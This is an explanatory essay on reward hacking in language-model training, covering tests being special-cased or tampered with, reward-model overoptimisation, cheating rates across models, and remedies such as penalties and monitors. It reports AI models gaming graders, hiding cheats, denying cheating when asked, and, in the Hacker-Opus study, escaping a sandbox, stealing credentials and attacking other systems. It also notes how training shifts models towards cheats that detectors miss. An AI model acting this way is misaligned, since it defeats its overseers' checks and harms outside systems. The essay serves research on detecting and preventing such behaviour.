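Language models that learn to program usually get a pass-or-fail reward from unit tests, which run the code on a few inputs and check the results. A model can pass without a working solution by special-casing, which means writing code that gives the expected results only for the tested inputs. It can also tamper with the tests or the program that runs them. An agent with access to files or the internet may find the answer there. NIST, the US standards agency, calls this solution contamination when the agent uses information that the task's designers didn't intend it to have.

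Group methods such as GRPO can reinforce cheating very efficiently. Suppose a problem is impossible to solve honestly, perhaps because its tests are broken, so the model can learn nothing from it except to cheat. If all eight answers in a group are honest failures, they get the same reward and the policy doesn't change. If one answer cheats and passes, its advantage is +0.875, or +2.65 with division by the standard deviation.

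Cheating can be a rare source of reward, and the algorithm can't strengthen a cheat that the policy never tries. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) trained four open models from the OLMo 3 and GPT-OSS families on programming problems whose tests had three known weaknesses. In one setting, the prompt included a description of the weaknesses and an instruction not to exploit them. All four models still learned to exploit them under most of the KL penalties tested.

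In another setting, the prompt contained no hint about the weaknesses, but the researchers had first fine-tuned the models on about 70,000 synthetic documents about them. Both OLMo models then learned to cheat during reinforcement learning, but neither GPT-OSS model did. Before reinforcement learning, the fine-tuned models very occasionally cheated without a hint, whereas the original models never did. The researchers had also removed easy problems, which left fewer honest successes to compete with the cheats.

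### Over-optimising a learned score

A reward model is harder to tamper with than a test file, but training can exploit its errors. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this effect. Because human ratings are expensive, the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters and treated its score as the true, or "gold", score. This model compared 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models on 90,000 of those comparisons, then optimised language models against the proxies and tracked the gold score.

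They used PPO and a simpler method called best-of-$n$, which samples $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. To measure how far each method had moved from the original policy, they used $d$, the square root of the KL divergence between the new policy and the original. The gold score's gain followed these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

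The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. Both curves rise to a peak and then fall, while the proxy score keeps climbing. According to the formulas, best-of-$n$ has lost its whole gain at twice the distance of its peak, and reinforcement learning at about 2.7 times the distance of its own peak. The researchers chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

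Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were hardly better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters didn't over-optimise more than one with 1.2 billion. This differs from what Pan and colleagues found, so a larger model doesn't always exploit a flawed reward more. A KL penalty made the gold score level off sooner but didn't raise it for a given distance from the original policy. Gao and colleagues compare its effect to stopping training early, and warn that this result may depend on their settings.

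Random scoring errors alone don't explain why the gold score falls. If the true scores and the errors are independent and normally distributed, the expected gold score rises with the proxy score, but more slowly. For example, when the errors have a third of the variance of the true scores, the expected gold score rises by three quarters of any gain in the proxy score. A fall in the gold score requires errors with a different distribution, or errors that favour particular kinds of answer.

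*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) models the second kind by writing the learned reward as a weighted sum of true quality and a spurious feature. That feature could be length or flattery. If raters tend to choose longer answers, or answers that agree with them, a reward model trained on their choices will reward length or agreement even where it adds nothing. In the next table, true quality has a weight of 0.8 and flattery 0.2.

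| Answer | True quality | Flattery | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 0.2 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Good and plain | 0.8 | 0 | 0.64 |
| Fairly good and flattering | 0.6 | 1 | 0.68 |

If the original policy gives all three answers equally often, average quality is 0.53. Suppose we then train with a KL penalty and gradually weaken it. At first, the best policy mostly stops giving the poor answer, and average quality rises to about 0.68. As the penalty weakens further, the flattering answer replaces the plain one and quality falls towards 0.60, even though the average proxy reward keeps rising. Gao and colleagues measured the same rise and fall.

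Models can exploit even a reward for honesty. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that its model Mythos Preview was gaming such a reward by adding excessive disclaimers and caveats (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). The model had also begun addressing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that never mentioned one. Anthropic discarded three days of training and changed the environments.

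Gao and colleagues had not found a clean rule for how much more data helps. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With $M$ comparisons and a limit of $K$ on the KL divergence, they prove for a simplified model that the best achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\ K\}}$$

Moving further from the original policy therefore stops helping once $K$ reaches about $\log M$. If the gain were exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 would raise the gain by only 40%.

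To test the dependence, they used data with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. The formula explained 99.2% of the variation in the smallest proxy's peak gold reward, but a plain $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so the two are hard to tell apart for that proxy. Growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$ fitted much worse. For these tests they used best-of-$n$ and a mathematical approximation to KL-penalised training, and did not train any policies.

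### From cheating to wider misbehaviour

A model that learns to cheat on tests may also start to misbehave in other settings. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic told a model about certain cheats, through synthetic documents or its prompt, and trained it on Anthropic's own coding environments, where those cheats worked. According to Golechha and colleagues, who set out to reproduce the work with open models, the original study's main finding was that once models had learned to cheat, they also misbehaved in unrelated tests.

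The reproduction confirmed this only in part. After learning to cheat from the documents, the OLMo models gave misaligned responses in 5.7% to 12.8% of cases, averaged over the tests. Most of the increase came from one test, Frame Colleague, where the rates ranged from 15% to 65%. The 32-billion-parameter model was clearly more misaligned than a control that had the same training with the cheats disabled. The evidence for the 7-billion-parameter model was weaker, because its control had also drifted towards misalignment.

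The documents alone raised misalignment in two of the four models before any reinforcement learning, an effect Anthropic had not observed. When the researchers combined the documents with hints in the prompt, GPT-OSS-120B learned to cheat but became less misaligned overall. Cheating in training therefore does not reliably lead to wider misbehaviour in these models.

Anthropic then tested the effect of much more training on hackable environments. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained Hacker-Opus, a model about the size of Claude Opus, on 80 real production environments that they knew to be hackable. In simulated cybersecurity tests, it broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to get an answer key. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward function. Before this training, the model never launched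 such attacks.

Hacker-Opus behaved well in tests that had no clear grader, and the researchers found no sign of self-preservation or attempts to sabotage research. They describe it as seeking reward within the current episode, which made it hard to recognise as misaligned in ordinary behavioural tests. Another language model simulated the results of its actions in the cybersecurity tests, so no real systems were at risk.

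Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, tested for reward-seeking without waiting for a model to cheat. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, they fine-tuned two copies of a model on opposite sets of synthetic documents. One set implied that the grader rewards a certain coding style while the user or developer wants another, and the other set reversed the two preferences. If the first copy used the first style 90% of the time and the second copy used it 10% of the time, the difference, called the grader gap, would be 80 percentage points, which would mean that the model mostly follows the grader.

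In checkpoints from an o3 training run without safety training, the gap tended to grow as reinforcement learning went on. In honesty tests, a late checkpoint's behaviour also depended much more than an early one's on what the model believed the grader rewarded. Training GPT-OSS-120B to reward-hack raised its gap from 33 to 86 points on one coding feature, but similar training changed Kimi K2.5 far less.

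### Cheating rates in released models

The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, and it includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The cheating rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Of the 20 models tested, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%. Google's Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen had rates of 8.0% and 18.6%. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) reports that the highest rate was 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. GPT-6.2 Astra is also one of the strongest public models, so more capable models don't necessarily cheat more.

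The tracker measures behaviour, not which reward, if any, caused it. A model might have learned to cheat from faulty tests, a reward model or examples in its training text. Gray Swan also counts some behaviour that doesn't exploit a scorer as cheating. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared build cache and deleted a large file that another team was still using.

Cheating rates depend heavily on the task and on how researchers look for cheating. In *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), the security firm Dreadnode ran 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and audited every run. Of the runs that passed, 37.1% involved cheating, and excluding them lowered the average pass rate from 41.5% to 26.1%. NIST had found cheating in 0.3% of its logs from the same benchmark, but that is a percentage of all logs, not just those of passing runs. NIST also cautions that its search may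 have missed cases.

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants shortcuts in coding tasks so that a program can detect more reliably when an agent uses one. Asking a model afterwards whether it cheated can't replace this check, because it may not admit it. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute found cheating on cybersecurity tasks by all five frontier models it tested, and that most didn't admit it when asked.

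Agents can also learn to cheat from one another without further training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round. After seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% did.

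### Remedies that change the reward

One way to limit over-optimisation is to bound the score, so that extremely high scores earn little extra. Suppose a reward model gives a typical answer 0, the best honest answer 2, and an answer that exploits its errors 10. The sigmoid function, $1/(1+e^{-x})$, turns these scores into 0.50, 0.88 and 1.00. The gap between the honest and exploitative answers was four times the gap between the typical and honest answers, and is now less than a third of it.

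Bounding doesn't change the order of the scores, so with enough training and no opposing term, the policy will still prefer the exploit. Bounding helps when another term opposes the exploit. With a KL penalty of weight 0.1, the best policy multiplies the original odds of the exploit against the honest answer by $e^{80}$ under the raw scores, but only by about 3.3 under the bounded ones. Under the bounded scores, it still multiplies the odds of an honest answer against a typical one by about 45. But bounding also compresses real differences between very good answers. Answers that score 4 and 6, for example, end up only 0.016 apart. And bounding does nothing about cheating on unit tests, because a pass-or-fail reward is already bounded.

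For tests, a designer can instead require an answer to pass several checkers. If each of two checkers misses 20% of cheats and their errors are independent, only 4% of cheats pass both. If both miss the same cheats, the second checker catches no additional ones. Requiring both can also reject more correct answers. If each wrongly rejects 5%, again independently, together they would reject almost 10%. The larger problem is that training reinforces whatever passes, so the policy can shift towards the cheats that both checkers miss. Kouremetis observed a similar shift when the instructions forbade cheating. Cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but the remaining cheats shifted from searching the web towards probing the test infrastructure.

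Rubrics have a related weakness, because averaging lets minor virtues offset a serious fault. Suppose a rubric has five equally weighted criteria, including factual accuracy. A false answer that meets the other four scores 0.80, while an accurate one that earns 70% on the others scores 0.76. If accuracy is a hard constraint, so that any false answer scores zero, the accurate answer wins. The GDPO experiments used such a constraint, with the length reward given only to correct answers. Accuracy rose, but so did the share of overlong answers.

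A hard constraint also makes the reward rarer, so in more groups every answer gets the same reward. The constraint works only as well as its checker. For example, a rule that every answer must acknowledge uncertainty could produce the same excessive caveats that Anthropic saw.

The most direct remedy is to repair the environments. In April 2026, Anthropic froze changes to its production training environments for about a month and rebuilt its review process. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration, and reinstated them only after fixing them. In the simulations where Hacker-Opus attacked outside systems, none of the publicly available models that Anthropic tested misbehaved to the same degree. Those models also differ from Hacker-Opus in other ways, so it's unclear from this comparison how much the repairs contributed.

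The repairs were also incomplete, because human reviewers dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms and automated monitors missed other faults. Anthropic suspects that the remaining faults contributed to incidents in which its models broke into real computer systems during security tests. Its audits before release had not warned of misalignment this severe. In a later assessment of the incidents, Anthropic found that biased reasoning had decreased over time across its production models, and tentatively credited updated training environments.

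### What baselines and normalisation do to a flawed reward

An unbiased baseline leaves the objective unchanged, flaws included, and can help the policy learn to exploit those flaws faster. In the earlier table, the plain answer has a proxy reward of 0.64 and the flattering answer 0.68. If a policy chooses between them with a single logit, starting at equal odds, the expected gradient is 0.01 towards flattery. Without a baseline, the estimate is +0.34 after a flattering answer and −0.32 after a plain one, so it takes 1,089 episodes for the standard error of the average to fall to 0.01. If the trainer subtracts the mean reward of 0.66, every episode gives an estimate of exactly 0.01 towards flattery, with no noise.

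Dividing by the standard deviation enlarges the flaw's effect, much as it amplified tiny score gaps in the Pref-GRPO experiments. In a group with four answers of each kind, the advantages grow from ±0.02 to ±1. The division can also cancel the benefit of a bounded score. With four honest answers and four exploitative ones, the advantages are ±1 whether the scores are 2 and 10 or 0.88 and 1.00.

Subtracting the same number from every reward and dividing by a positive one can't change the ranking of the answers to a prompt. Gao and colleagues recentred and rescaled their reward models only after the experiments, and note that this doesn't affect best-of-$n$, because the top answer stays the same. Normalising several parts of a reward separately can change the ranking, but only because it gives the parts new weights. To make cheating rank below honest failure, the designer has to change the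 reward itself. Suppose a detector catches one cheat in a group of eight answers, and the other seven are honest failures with a reward of 0. If the cheat also gets 0, all eight rewards are equal and the policy learns nothing from the group. If the cheat gets −1, subtracting the group's mean gives it an advantage of −0.875 and each honest failure +0.125, so the policy learns to avoid the cheat.

A penalty works only if the detector catches enough cheats. Suppose it catches a share $c$ of them, a caught cheat earns $-P$, an uncaught one earns 1, and an honest failure earns 0. Cheating then has a lower expected reward than failing honestly if

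$$P > \frac{1-c}{c}$$

With $c = 0.9$, a penalty of 0.12 is enough, while with $c = 0.5$ it has to exceed 1. But this calculation assumes that the detector is equally likely to catch every cheat. If the policy can distinguish the cheats that the detector misses, those still earn 1, and training will favour them however large the penalty is. When Anthropic added a real-time monitor to its training environments, it modified the monitor to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it.
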